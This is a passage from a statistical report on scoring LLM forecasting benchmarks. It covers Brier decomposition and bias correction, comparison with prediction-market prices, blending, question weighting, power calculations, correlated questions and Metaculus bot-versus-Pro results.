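The sum covers every bin with at least two forecasts. Corrected discrimination subtracts the same amount and adds o(1 − o)/(N − 1). The correction also adds that term to uncertainty, so the total doesn't change. In the table above, the correction subtracts 0.0059 and lowers miscalibration from 0.008 to 0.002, so most of that forecaster's apparent overconfidence could be chance.

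Siegert tested the correction on 100 simulated samples of 250 forecasts each, where the true miscalibration was 0.0338. On average, the uncorrected estimate was 0.0032 too high and the corrected one was 0.0012 too low. The correction removed most of the bias, but the standard deviation of individual estimates was about 0.012 with or without it.

Corrected miscalibration can come out negative. Replacing negative values with zero brings back the upward bias when organizers average over many models or groups. Using fewer bins also reduces the bias, as does using the logit curve from the section on price biases, which has only two parameters to estimate.

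### How pooling hides errors

Suppose a model forecasts a 20% probability for every question in a benchmark. Half the questions are obscure, and 10% of those events happen. The other half are salient, and 30% of those events happen.

| | Forecast | Frequency | Miscalibration | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure questions | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Salient questions | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
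| Average of the two groups | | | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| All questions pooled | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The model looks perfectly calibrated when the questions are pooled, although it is ten points off on every question. Pooling doesn't change the Brier score, but it counts the squared error of 0.01 as uncertainty, which is supposed to be the part that no forecaster can reduce.

Pooling can also create discrimination. A program that uses only the two base rates, forecasting 10% on every obscure question and 30% on every salient one, has no discrimination within either group but a pooled discrimination of 0.01.

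Averaging can also hide miscalibration in market prices. Le's Kalshi prices are too close to 0.5 in politics and too extreme in weather markets near their close, so the exchange as a whole can look better calibrated than either topic. Calculating all three terms separately for each question group avoids this, but smaller groups have more chance error. If one round's 250 market questions were sorted into six groups of ten bins each, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average measured miscalibration of about 0.038. Two or three bins per group, with the correction, are more sensible. An organizer needs about 64 questions in a group to detect that a forecast of 20% is ten points off.

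### Weights for mixed topics and durations

Murphy's formula counts every forecast equally, so if systems forecast every day, a question open for 200 days has twenty times the influence of one open for ten. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, worked out the formula's three terms for forecasts with unequal weights. Their example is a US intelligence tournament in which each question counts equally, so with J questions, each daily forecast on a question open for n days gets a weight of 1/(J × n).

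In the formulas, the total weight of the forecasts in a bin replaces nₖ/N, and weighted shares replace oₖ and o. Other weights work too, so a benchmark could give its 7-day and 180-day forecasts equal total weight even though far more of the 7-day ones have resolved. Weighting doesn't fix the pooling problem, so each group still needs its own terms.

When topics are mixed, uncertainty and discrimination also depend on how the questions are worded, because the wording decides which outcome counts as "yes". Suppose a forecaster gives every change in the status quo a 10% chance, and 10% of the changes happen. If every question asks whether something will change, the uncertainty is 0.09 and the discrimination is zero. If half the questions ask instead whether things will stay the same, the same opinions become a mix of 10% and 90% forecasts, with an uncertainty of 0.25 and a discrimination of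 0.16. The Brier score is 0.09 in both cases.

Merkle and Hartman deal with this by randomly shuffling each question's labels, calculating the terms, and averaging over many shuffles. This method makes the result independent of the wording and extends to questions with more than two answers, but it can hide a general bias toward "yes". If a model forecasts 60% for events that happen half the time and 40% for events that happen 30% of the time, it is ten points too high on both. After shuffling, the 60% bin contains events with frequencies of 50% and 70%, and the errors cancel. Keeping the labels is safer when "yes" means the same thing throughout, as in questions about whether a change will happen.

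They applied the method to four forecasting systems that made daily forecasts on the same 76 questions. The scores here add up the errors over all possible answers, so they are higher than the Brier scores elsewhere in this report.

| | Brier score | Discrimination | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.353 | 0.607 | 0.198 |
| System 2 | 0.320 | 0.597 | 0.149 |
| System 3 | 0.333 | 0.573 | 0.138 |
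| System 4 | 0.349 | 0.553 | 0.136 |

System 1 has the worst score but the best discrimination, and it would rank first if its miscalibration were removed. A developer could probably fix much of the miscalibration with a simple adjustment, whereas System 4 would need better information to improve.

The table has 8,968 daily forecasts per system, but forecasts for the same question on consecutive days share one outcome, so the evidence is closer to 76 observations. Ferro and Fricker's correction would therefore be far too small if nₖ counted days. Merkle and Hartman's intervals reflect only the random shuffling of labels, so they don't show how much the results would change with other questions. The method also needs every system to forecast the same questions at the same times, which LLMs can do easily.

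### Where an edge over the market comes from

When a model and the market price cover the same questions, the uncertainty term is identical and cancels. The model's edge, meaning the price's Brier score minus the model's, is then

edge = (model's discrimination − price's discrimination) − (model's miscalibration − price's miscalibration)

In the example below, a quarter of the events have a true probability of 10%, a quarter 30%, a quarter 70% and a quarter 90%. A thin market prices the first two groups at 0.30 and the last two at 0.70. The prices therefore don't separate the groups within each pair. They are also ten points too close to 0.5, because the pairs average 20% and 80%.

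| | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | |
| Model that corrects prices | 0.20, 0.80 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Model with new information | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The two models have the same edge. The first has no information about the events and has learned only that these prices are too close to 0.5. If it applies the same correction in a liquid market whose prices of 0.20 and 0.80 are already well calibrated, it will forecast 0.09 and 0.91 and score 0.011 worse than the market. The second model's advantage doesn't depend on the market being badly calibrated.

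Higher discrimination doesn't prove that a model has new information either. A model that corrects prices differently for each topic separates questions that the market prices alike, which raises its discrimination in the pooled data. For example, if the market price is 20% for both groups in the pooling example, a model that answers 10% for one group and 30% for the other gains 0.01 in discrimination just by knowing which group a question belongs to. Calculating the edge within each group counts that gain as calibration instead.

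In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) expect a good model to have an edge of 0.01 to 0.03 over well-calibrated, heavily traded markets. Their benchmark takes questions from Polymarket, has AI agents submit sealed forecasts through a public blockchain, and compares them with the market's midpoint at the deadline. When the price is almost perfectly calibrated, an agent can beat it only through better discrimination, and any miscalibration of its own reduces the gain. The range is a judgment based on published scores, and the live benchmark had produced no results when they wrote. The leaders on ForecastBench beat the market by about 0.02, which is within this range.

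Edges this small take many questions to detect. If p is the model's forecast, b the price and q the event's true probability, the edge on one question has a variance of 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume coin-flip questions and a typical disagreement of 15 points. An 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02 then takes about 350 questions, and an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400. A model that disagrees with the price only when it has good reason needs fewer. If its forecast differs from the price by ten points and equals the true probability each time, its edge is also 0.01, but about 620 questions are enough.

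Their paper also contains a leaderboard of simulated agents labeled with the names of real models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The results are not evidence about those models, but they do show the small-sample problem. The simulated market has a miscalibration of 0.0079 on about 350 forecasts in ten bins, and chance alone would produce about 0.0055. One agent appears to beat the market through better calibration, but its advantage of 0.003 is too small to distinguish from chance.

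### Copying the price

A model that repeats the price has the same discrimination and miscalibration as the price, so its edge is zero. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the best LLM on ForecastBench, nearly did this. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

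ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. Including the price raised the Brier Index by a median of about 16 points, and 29 of the 30 runs improved.

A high correlation with the market price is weaker evidence of copying than the paired runs are. If prices have a standard deviation of 0.35, a model that works independently and lands within about five points of the price will have a correlation of 0.99. Near-certain questions also inflate the share of forecasts that match the price, because two forecasters can both say 1% without copying. Among the top 30 entries on ForecastBench, one anonymous system was within half a point of the price on 67% of its forecasts and another on 58%, but half of the market questions are near-certain. Counting matches only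 on questions priced between 0.2 and 0.8 would give better evidence of copying.

Hiding the price doesn't fully solve the problem when a model can search the web. Good Judgment suspects that other entrants look up live prices when they submit, and there is some evidence for this. In a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve rate decisions in July 2026, an AI system did as well as the market, and according to Dominus its output said that it relied on market trackers.

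Dominus also tested whether each of 527 ForecastBench entries beat the market price, by resampling each entry's resolved questions 2,000 times. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The uncorrected values deserve some weight because FRI and Good Judgment had singled out those two before the test.

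The test is slightly harsher than it sounds. Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were given, but the scores use the due-date price, so some of the 442 may have matched the frozen price they saw. A forecaster that loses to the price can also still add something to it, because a badly calibrated model's forecasts can contain information that traders missed.

### Added log-likelihood

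To measure what a forecaster adds, one can check whether its forecasts improve predictions that already use the price. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect resolved questions, each with a price m, a forecast p and an outcome.
2. Fit the curve logit(q) = a + b · logit(m) and calculate its average log-likelihood, meaning the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened.
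3. Fit a second curve that adds the forecast, logit(q) = a + b · logit(m) + c · logit(p), and calculate its average log-likelihood.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The result is the added log-likelihood per forecast, in nats (natural-log units). A model that copies the price adds nothing, because its forecast p equals the price m. A model that stretches all prices by the same rule also adds nothing, because the first curve already has its own slope and intercept. An overconfident model still gets credit for information the price lacks, because the second curve can shrink its forecasts.

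If the market prices a set of questions at 50%, a forecaster who correctly sorts them into 52% and 48% groups adds about 0.001 nats. Sorting them into 71% and 29% groups adds about 0.09 nats.

Vaticinus Research reports that frontier LLMs added about 0.001 nats of information beyond the price over 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, with 370,972 forecasts. Superforecasters added 0.09 nats in the one round with human data. Newer models did no better. The trend over the two years was slightly downward, and models released in 2026 averaged −0.002 nats.

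Small samples inflate this measure as well, because an extra term always improves the fit to the data used for fitting. The expected inflation with N resolved questions is 1/(2N), which is 0.002 for a model with 250 questions but 0.0125 in a recent round where only 40 have resolved. Without a correction for this, the newest models would look the most informative. The correction lowered the models' average from 0.0046 to 0.0012. The superforecasters' average fell proportionally less, from 0.109 to 0.091.

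Vaticinus Research also examined 46 pairs of model runs, one run in each pair with the price in the prompt and one without. The price moved forecasts about eight points closer to the market and improved the typical Brier score by 0.033. The added log-likelihood stayed near zero, at 0.001 without the price and 0.003 with it. So the price had not masked any independent knowledge in the models that scored better with it.

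Added log-likelihood works for groups of forecasters but is too noisy for individuals. Model rankings from two halves of the questions had a correlation of 0.09 for added log-likelihood and 0.87 for the Brier score, so a leaderboard based on added log-likelihood would be close to random.

The gap between 0.001 and 0.09 probably overstates the difference between LLMs and people. Most of the models had no web search, and a model whose training data ended months earlier is unlikely to know anything that today's traders don't. The systems that outside teams entered, many with research tools, added 0.004 nats, but this gain falls to about zero if their best round is excluded.

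Part of the superforecasters' 0.09-nat advantage may come from fresher information rather than better judgment. On 56 questions, their median scored 0.087 and the price used by Vaticinus Research scored 0.131. Dominus, with 57 questions from the same round, gives the due-date price a score of 0.1003. The gap between the two price scores is most likely because Vaticinus used the frozen price. The superforecasters made their forecasts over the following days and could have seen newer news or prices. Even on the same 56 questions as the models, the human advantage of 0.087 has an interval from 0.004 to 0.177. Vaticinus lists the single human round among the study's limitations.

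### Blending models with the market

If a model knows something the price lacks, a weighted average of the two should beat the price alone. There is an exact formula for this. If the model gets weight w,

blend's score = w × model's score + (1 − w) × price's score − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the average squared difference between the model's forecasts and the prices. A blend can therefore beat the price only if D is larger than the model's deficit, the amount by which its own score trails. A model that is 0.02 worse than the market must disagree with it by more than √0.02, about 14 points, in a typical case. The best weight is ½ − deficit/(2D).

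Alur and colleagues found that blending the AIA Forecaster's forecasts with market prices beat either alone on their 322 questions from liquid markets. The model scored 0.126, the market 0.111 and the blend, with a third of the weight on the model, 0.106 (lower is better). On ForecastBench's 76 market questions, the model beat the market, and adding the price slightly worsened its score, from 0.075 to 0.079.

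The AIA Forecaster is more elaborate than the models in the Vaticinus study. It searches the web repeatedly, averages ten forecasts, and uses a supervising LLM to look into their disagreements. Its last step stretches the result, multiplying its log-odds by 1.73 to move it away from 50%. On ForecastBench, this stretching alone improved the score of a plain average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Stretching doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so the whole gain comes from better calibration.

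The main doubt about the blend is that its web searches may have leaked answers, because the system ran them after the questions had resolved. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results revealed later information, and in their worst case this changed the ForecastBench score by only 0.0007. Other search tools leak far more. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) reran searches on 60 settled questions with date filters switched on. With one provider, the results nearly stated the answer for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 using those results and 0.224 using results saved before the answers were known. In its one leak-free test, on live markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, but with only 64 questions the difference could be chance.

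Prophet Arena, the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gives every model the same news and current market prices, so each forecast is already a kind of blend of the price and the model's own judgment. It covers 1,367 resolved events and reports small calibration errors and promising returns from betting on the forecasts. Because the models see the price, their good calibration may simply come from the market. The returns are better evidence that models can add something, though they depend heavily on low-priced contracts. The models also absorbed new information more slowly than the market as events neared resolution.

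Tao and colleagues provide the best recent test, because no later information could leak to the models and the models never saw the price. In September 2026 they chose 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, all priced between 10% and 90%, and every two days they saved the results from four search services. After the questions resolved, the models read the saved results in order and made a forecast at each date. The scores below are for the last date before each event.

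| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |
| Average forecast of the last four models | 0.219 |
| 20% that average, 80% price | 0.179 |

Even the blend with only 20% weight on the models was slightly worse than the price alone. The formula for blends explains this result and why the AIA Forecaster did better.

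| | Model's deficit | Average squared disagreement (D) | Best weight on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, liquid markets | 0.015 | 0.044 | about a third |
| ForecastGym, last date | 0.043 | 0.034 | none |
| ForecastGym, all dates | 0.025 | 0.026 | close to none |

On the last date, the ForecastGym models typically disagreed with the market by about 18 points, nearly as much as the AIA Forecaster did, but their disagreements were wrong more often.

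In Murphy's decomposition, the average of the four models was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its discrimination, so adjusting the probabilities would not close the gap. The models came within 0.004 of the market on standard sports bets, and almost all of the shortfall was on other questions.

Tao and colleagues used an LLM that knew the outcomes to diagnose the 111 cases where the models trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never saw as to information they misread. For one album, every search service returned sales projections of 46,000 units or fewer, while the market gave a 99% chance to sales above 50,000. The album sold 61,000. This kind of diagnosis is easy to overdo, since a judge that knows the answer can usually find a fact that pointed to it. But switching the search service changed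 Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst of the four main models. This also suggests that the models were limited mainly by the evidence they received.

The models may do better with better tools, since they read short text extracts rather than full pages and answered once per date. When Gemini could see the price and trade on it, its score improved by 0.018, but it still trailed the market by 0.010 and made no significant profit. The batch is also small, with 144 resolved questions, and nearly three quarters of the original 150 were about sports and culture. A system that follows sales data or official statistics directly might have the information these models lacked, but the saved questions can't be used to test this because they contain only what the search services returned.

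## Combining question groups and testing differences

A model can beat the reference forecast on some question groups and lose to it on others, so its overall score depends on how much each group counts. The score also depends on chance, because most groups contain too few resolved questions to measure a small advantage.

### A worked scorecard

The numbers in this example are made up. A model and a reference each forecast the same 1,000 questions, all of which have resolved. Before anyone made a forecast, the organizers sorted the questions into four groups by salience and horizon. The advantage is the reference's Brier score minus the model's, so a positive advantage means the model did better.

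| Group | Questions | Advantage | Standard error | Advantage in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient, short horizon | 400 | −0.010 | 0.0050 | −2.0 |
| Salient, long horizon | 50 | −0.015 | 0.0141 | −1.1 |
| Obscure, short horizon | 500 | +0.012 | 0.0045 | +2.7 |
| Obscure, long horizon | 50 | +0.002 | 0.0141 | +0.1 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average. For n independent questions it is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the advantage across questions. The example uses σ = 0.10 for every group, which is the value the variance formula in the previous section gives for coin-flip questions on which the two forecasts differ by ten percentage points. A real scorecard should estimate σ separately for each group, because σ is much smaller for near-certain questions.

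If every question counts equally, the model leads:

(400 × −0.010 + 50 × −0.015 + 500 × 0.012 + 50 × 0.002) / 1,000 = +0.00135

If every group counts equally, it trails:

(−0.010 − 0.015 + 0.012 + 0.002) / 4 = −0.00275

### Choosing the weights

Both totals are correct, but they use different weights, which reflect a judgment about how much each kind of question matters. Counting every question equally gives obscure short-horizon questions, as a group, ten times the weight of obscure long-horizon ones, only because they are easier to collect. If the organizers generated another 500 obscure short-horizon questions with the same result, the model's lead would grow from 0.00135 to 0.0049 without any change in the model.

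| Weighting | Weight on each group, in the order above | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of questions | 40%, 5%, 50%, 5% | +0.00135 | 0.0032 |
| Equal groups | 25% each | −0.00275 | 0.0053 |
| For a user who mostly asks long-horizon questions | 10%, 40%, 10%, 40% | −0.0050 | 0.0080 |

The standard error of a total is the square root of Σ w²s², where w is a group's weight and s its standard error. Moving weight to small groups makes the total noisier. All three totals in the table are within one standard error of zero, so the example gives no good evidence about who is ahead overall.

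Organizers should publish the weights before the first forecast, because afterwards the model's developer has a reason to argue for weighting questions equally and a rival has a reason to argue for weighting groups equally. Filtering questions can also change the weights unintentionally. Paleka and colleagues found that more than half of the questions on Manifold each month had fewer than 12 forecasters, and that requiring a minimum number of forecasters disproportionately removes questions that resolve quickly.

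Reporting results under a second weighting shows how much the choice of weighting affects them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the Prophet Arena paper, reweighted the events toward a more even spread of categories and found the same performance patterns.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Organizers can calculate in advance how small a gap their benchmark can detect. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the gap is real, the test finds it four times out of five. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent questions is

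n = 7.85 × σ² / gap²

| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed if σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 200 |
| 0.01 | about 800 |
| 0.005 | about 3,100 |
| 0.0025 | about 12,600 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's figure of about 350 questions for a gap of 0.02 is higher because they assume σ = 0.15 and use a one-sided test.

ForecastBench adds 250 market questions every two weeks, so collecting 3,100 would take half a year, even if they all resolved immediately and no two concerned the same event. Weighting the groups equally raises the requirement to about 8,700 questions when the group sizes are as uneven as in the example. Collecting the same number of questions in each group would bring it back to 3,100.

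A single group of 50 questions is only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.04 or more. That is more than twice the superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench, so the two long-horizon rows of the scorecard are nearly uninformative.

### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

The figure σ = 0.10 assumes a paired comparison, in which both sides answer the same questions and the organizers analyze the difference on each one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the variance of that difference:

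Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is large when both forecasters do badly on the same questions, as they usually do. Suppose each forecaster's Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.92. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 0.10, and detecting a gap of 0.005 takes about 3,100 shared questions. If the forecasters answered separate sets of questions, the standard deviation would be 0.35 and each forecaster would need about 39,000 questions.

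Overlapping error bars on a leaderboard are a poor guide to whether two models differ, because the bars include variation in how hard the questions are. Miller recommends reporting the difference between the two models' scores, along with its standard error and the correlation between the scores.

LLMs add another source of noise, because the same model can give different forecasts when asked the same question twice. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing models, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In Miller's example, which uses answers that are simply right or wrong, two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The limit is probably lower in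 forecasting, because repeated runs don't reduce the noise from how events happen to turn out. Organizers should average the scores and not the forecasts, since averaging the forecasts creates a new and usually better forecaster.

### Related questions fail together

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent, but a benchmark might ask who will win an election, whether turnout will exceed 60%, which party will control the legislature and whether the currency will fall the next day. A forecaster that misjudges the election will probably get several of these wrong.

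If each event has m questions and the advantages on questions about the same event have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 500 obscure short-horizon questions in the scorecard concern 100 events, with five questions each, and ρ is 0.3. The factor is then 2.2, so the 500 questions carry as much information as 227 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.0045 to 0.0066. The advantage of 0.012, which was the only clear result on the scorecard, falls from 2.7 standard errors to 1.8 and is no longer clear.

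Few researchers have measured this correlation for forecasts. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) tested three LLMs on prediction markets at several dates per market and found within-market correlations from 0.008 to 0.141. At 0.141, the advantage in the example would still be 2.1 standard errors. Questions that depend on the same election could be much more correlated than forecasts about one market made two weeks apart. The study had 65 observations because it treated each market as one. With σ = 0.10, 65 observations would be enough to detect a gap of 0.035.

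In other kinds of AI tests, ignoring the correlation makes standard errors much too small. Miller found that the correct standard error for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical LLM evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a benchmark needs four times as many questions as its organizers think.

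Bootstrapping by event handles the problem without a formula for each case:

1. Before scoring, assign every question to an event. Questions that share a cause belong together even if they are in different groups.
2. Draw events at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
3. Take all the questions for the drawn events and recalculate each group's advantage and the weighted total.
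4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average, where a formula gives the same answer. Bootstrapping is more useful for a weighted total whose groups share events. It still gives intervals that are too narrow with only a handful of events, because a few events can't show how much events vary in general.

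Paleka and colleagues describe an extreme case with 100 questions, each about whether a different cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. One who gives five front-runners 10% each, including the eventual winner, and the rest about 0.5% has worse measured calibration but a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. Neither result is strong evidence, because the 100 questions share a single outcome and so count as one observation.

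### How correlated questions reward gambling

Correlation between questions also changes which forecaster is likely to come first. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster answering many questions in September 2024 about US policy in 2025. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners of the presidential election. A forecaster who wants to top the ranking picks one winner and answers as if the result were certain, which gives about an even chance of appearing highly skilled.

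They work this out with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether a whole series of flips lands heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. Nobody sees the hidden coin, so the honest forecast for every flip is 50%. Paleka and colleagues use the log score, and the same example in expected Brier scores looks like this:

| Forecast for every flip | If the flips favor heads | If the flips favor tails | Average |
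|---|---|---|---|
| 67% heads | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 33% heads | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 50% heads | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but finishes second in both cases. With 100 flips, it comes first only about 4% of the time. The Brier score is still proper, but the ranking rewards gamblers because first place depends on the best actual score, not the best expected score. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who described structuring the answers to maximize the probability of winning.

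It is unclear whether LLMs gamble in this way, since their answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But a leaderboard can have the same problem even if no model gambles deliberately. If many models lean in different directions, the one that happened to lean the right way comes first, and its score overstates its skill. Even if no model leans either way, the top scorer among ten equally good models will appear, on average, about 1.5 standard errors better than it is, if their errors are independent.

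Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. In the coin example, a gambler who picks a side at random in each period beats the honest forecaster 50% of the time over one long period, 25% over two periods and about 5% over ten. The forecast dates have to change along with the questions, so that the result of the 2024 election is unknown in only one period. Ten periods are still too few if a hundred gamblers enter, because about five would beat the honest forecaster by luck.

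### Errors that more questions don't fix

A narrow interval means that random error is small, but some other errors don't shrink as organizers add questions. Paleka and colleagues found several in tests on past questions. One is that the choice of questions can reveal the answer. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 and contains only resolved questions can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another had resolved early in this way. If this clue lowers one model's Brier score on those questions in the first benchmark from 0.15 to zero, its overall score improves by 0.0057, which is more than the smallest gap that 3,100 questions can detect.

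The wording of questions written from news articles can give away the answers. A small 2021 language model trained on such questions, with no access to news, correctly answered up to 80% of the four-choice questions in one set, compared with 25% for guessing. Organizers can run the same check on their own questions with little compute.

Stated training cutoffs are also inexact. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it described a meeting between Biden and Xi on November 15. The model may have guessed the date, since the press had already discussed a November visit. The researchers suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff.

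When some answers are recorded wrongly, complete honesty no longer gets the best expected log score. If a share η of the answers is wrong and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster does best by never going below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above one minus that. With 2% wrong answers, the limits are 3.8% and 96.2%. Using them improves the log score by only about 0.0008, but the gain would be larger on a benchmark full of near-certain questions.

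### Pulling small groups toward the overall mean

The scorecard's largest advantage or deficit in absolute terms is −0.015, on 50 salient long-horizon questions. Small groups often produce the most extreme results because they have the most chance error. A standard correction, called shrinkage, moves each group's result toward the overall mean, and moves noisy results further:

adjusted advantage = k × group's advantage + (1 − k) × overall mean, with k = t² / (t² + s²)

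Here s is the group's standard error, and t is how much true advantages typically vary between groups. Suppose we estimate from earlier rounds that t is 0.01.

| Group | Advantage | k | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient, short horizon | −0.010 | 0.80 | −0.0077 |
| Salient, long horizon | −0.015 | 0.33 | −0.0041 |
| Obscure, short horizon | +0.012 | 0.83 | +0.0102 |
| Obscure, long horizon | +0.002 | 0.33 | +0.0016 |

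The salient long-horizon group no longer looks like the model's worst. That may be too generous, because the model also did badly on the 400 salient short-horizon questions, and the two groups probably have something in common. Pulling the long-horizon group's estimate toward that of the salient short-horizon group would leave it near −0.012. The organizers should choose the target in advance, as they do with the weights, because the choice is a judgment.

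Adjusted results shouldn't go into the headline total. With equal weights, the four adjusted advantages average almost exactly zero instead of −0.00275. The formula's overall mean counts every question equally, so the adjustment brings back some of the weighting that the organizers decided against.

### Testing many groups at once

A leaderboard with ten models and four question groups needs 40 comparisons to test each model against the reference in each group. If every model were exactly as good as the reference, about two comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 87%.

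The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false results among those a benchmark reports as real. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% × 1/m, where m is the number of tests, the second smallest with 5% × 2/m, and so on. It then accepts the last result whose p-value falls below its limit and all those before it.

| Group | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
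|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure, short horizon | 0.007 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Salient, short horizon | 0.046 | 0.025 | No |
| Salient, long horizon | 0.29 | 0.0375 | No |
| Obscure, long horizon | 0.89 | 0.05 | No |

The model's deficit on salient short-horizon questions would be statistically significant if tested alone, but not after correcting for four tests. On a leaderboard with 40 tests, even the obscure short-horizon result would be significant only if at least five others had p-values about as small. Correcting for multiple tests has also changed conclusions on real benchmarks, including in the comparison of 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price.

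When a paper reports no correction for multiple comparisons, a quick check is to compare the number of significant differences with the number expected by luck. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compares every pair of human and AI evaluators on predictions for 30 venture projects. Of 253 pairs, 96 differed significantly at the 90% level. If all the evaluators were equally good, about 25 would have. Most of the 96 differences are therefore probably real, though the count doesn't show which ones.

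### FutureEval as a paired design

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments test humans and bots on the same questions at nearly the same time, unlike the comparison behind the Forecasting Research Institute's parity finding. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season. Metaculus drew 100 of the 327 bot questions at random, with some scheduling constraints, and gave them to the ten Pros, who had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

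Metaculus chose the ten bots for the bot team by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer. If it had picked the bots that did best on the shared questions, luck would have inflated the team's score. Metaculus also gave lower weights to some related bot-only questions. Without those weights, the same ten bots led the leaderboard, but the eighth and tenth swapped places.

For yes/no questions that resolve "yes", the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability). A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less.

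| Season | Bot team against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to +6.1 |

The summer interval is an estimate based on Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935. The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. The change from spring to summer is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.784), and the four seasons before spring 2026 show no clear trend.

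The last two seasons don't prove that bots and Pros are equal. The spring interval implies that scores vary by about 18 points from question to question. With that much variation, detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 shared questions. The spring season had 99 after one question dropped out, so this would take about 17 seasons of that size.

The Pros also did better on 64% of the spring questions. If each side were equally likely to win a question, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The averages were close because the bots' wins were by larger margins. So the Pros were probably ahead on a typical question that season, but a few large misses erased most of their lead.

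Comparisons between individuals favor the Pros more clearly. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. Wilson cautions that the more individuals one compares, the more likely someone is to be ranked wrongly by luck.

The results by question type are much weaker evidence. The margins of error below assume that scores vary as much within each type as they do overall.

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Spring questions | Approximate margin of error, spring |
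|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.5 | 63 | ±4.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 | 9 | ±12 |
| Numeric, continuous | −23.2 | +3.5 | 21 | ±8 |

The bots beat the Pros on numeric questions in spring, but all three spring results could be due to chance. Confirming a six-point difference between numeric and yes/no questions would take about 145 questions of each type. Wilson also advises against relying on these results.

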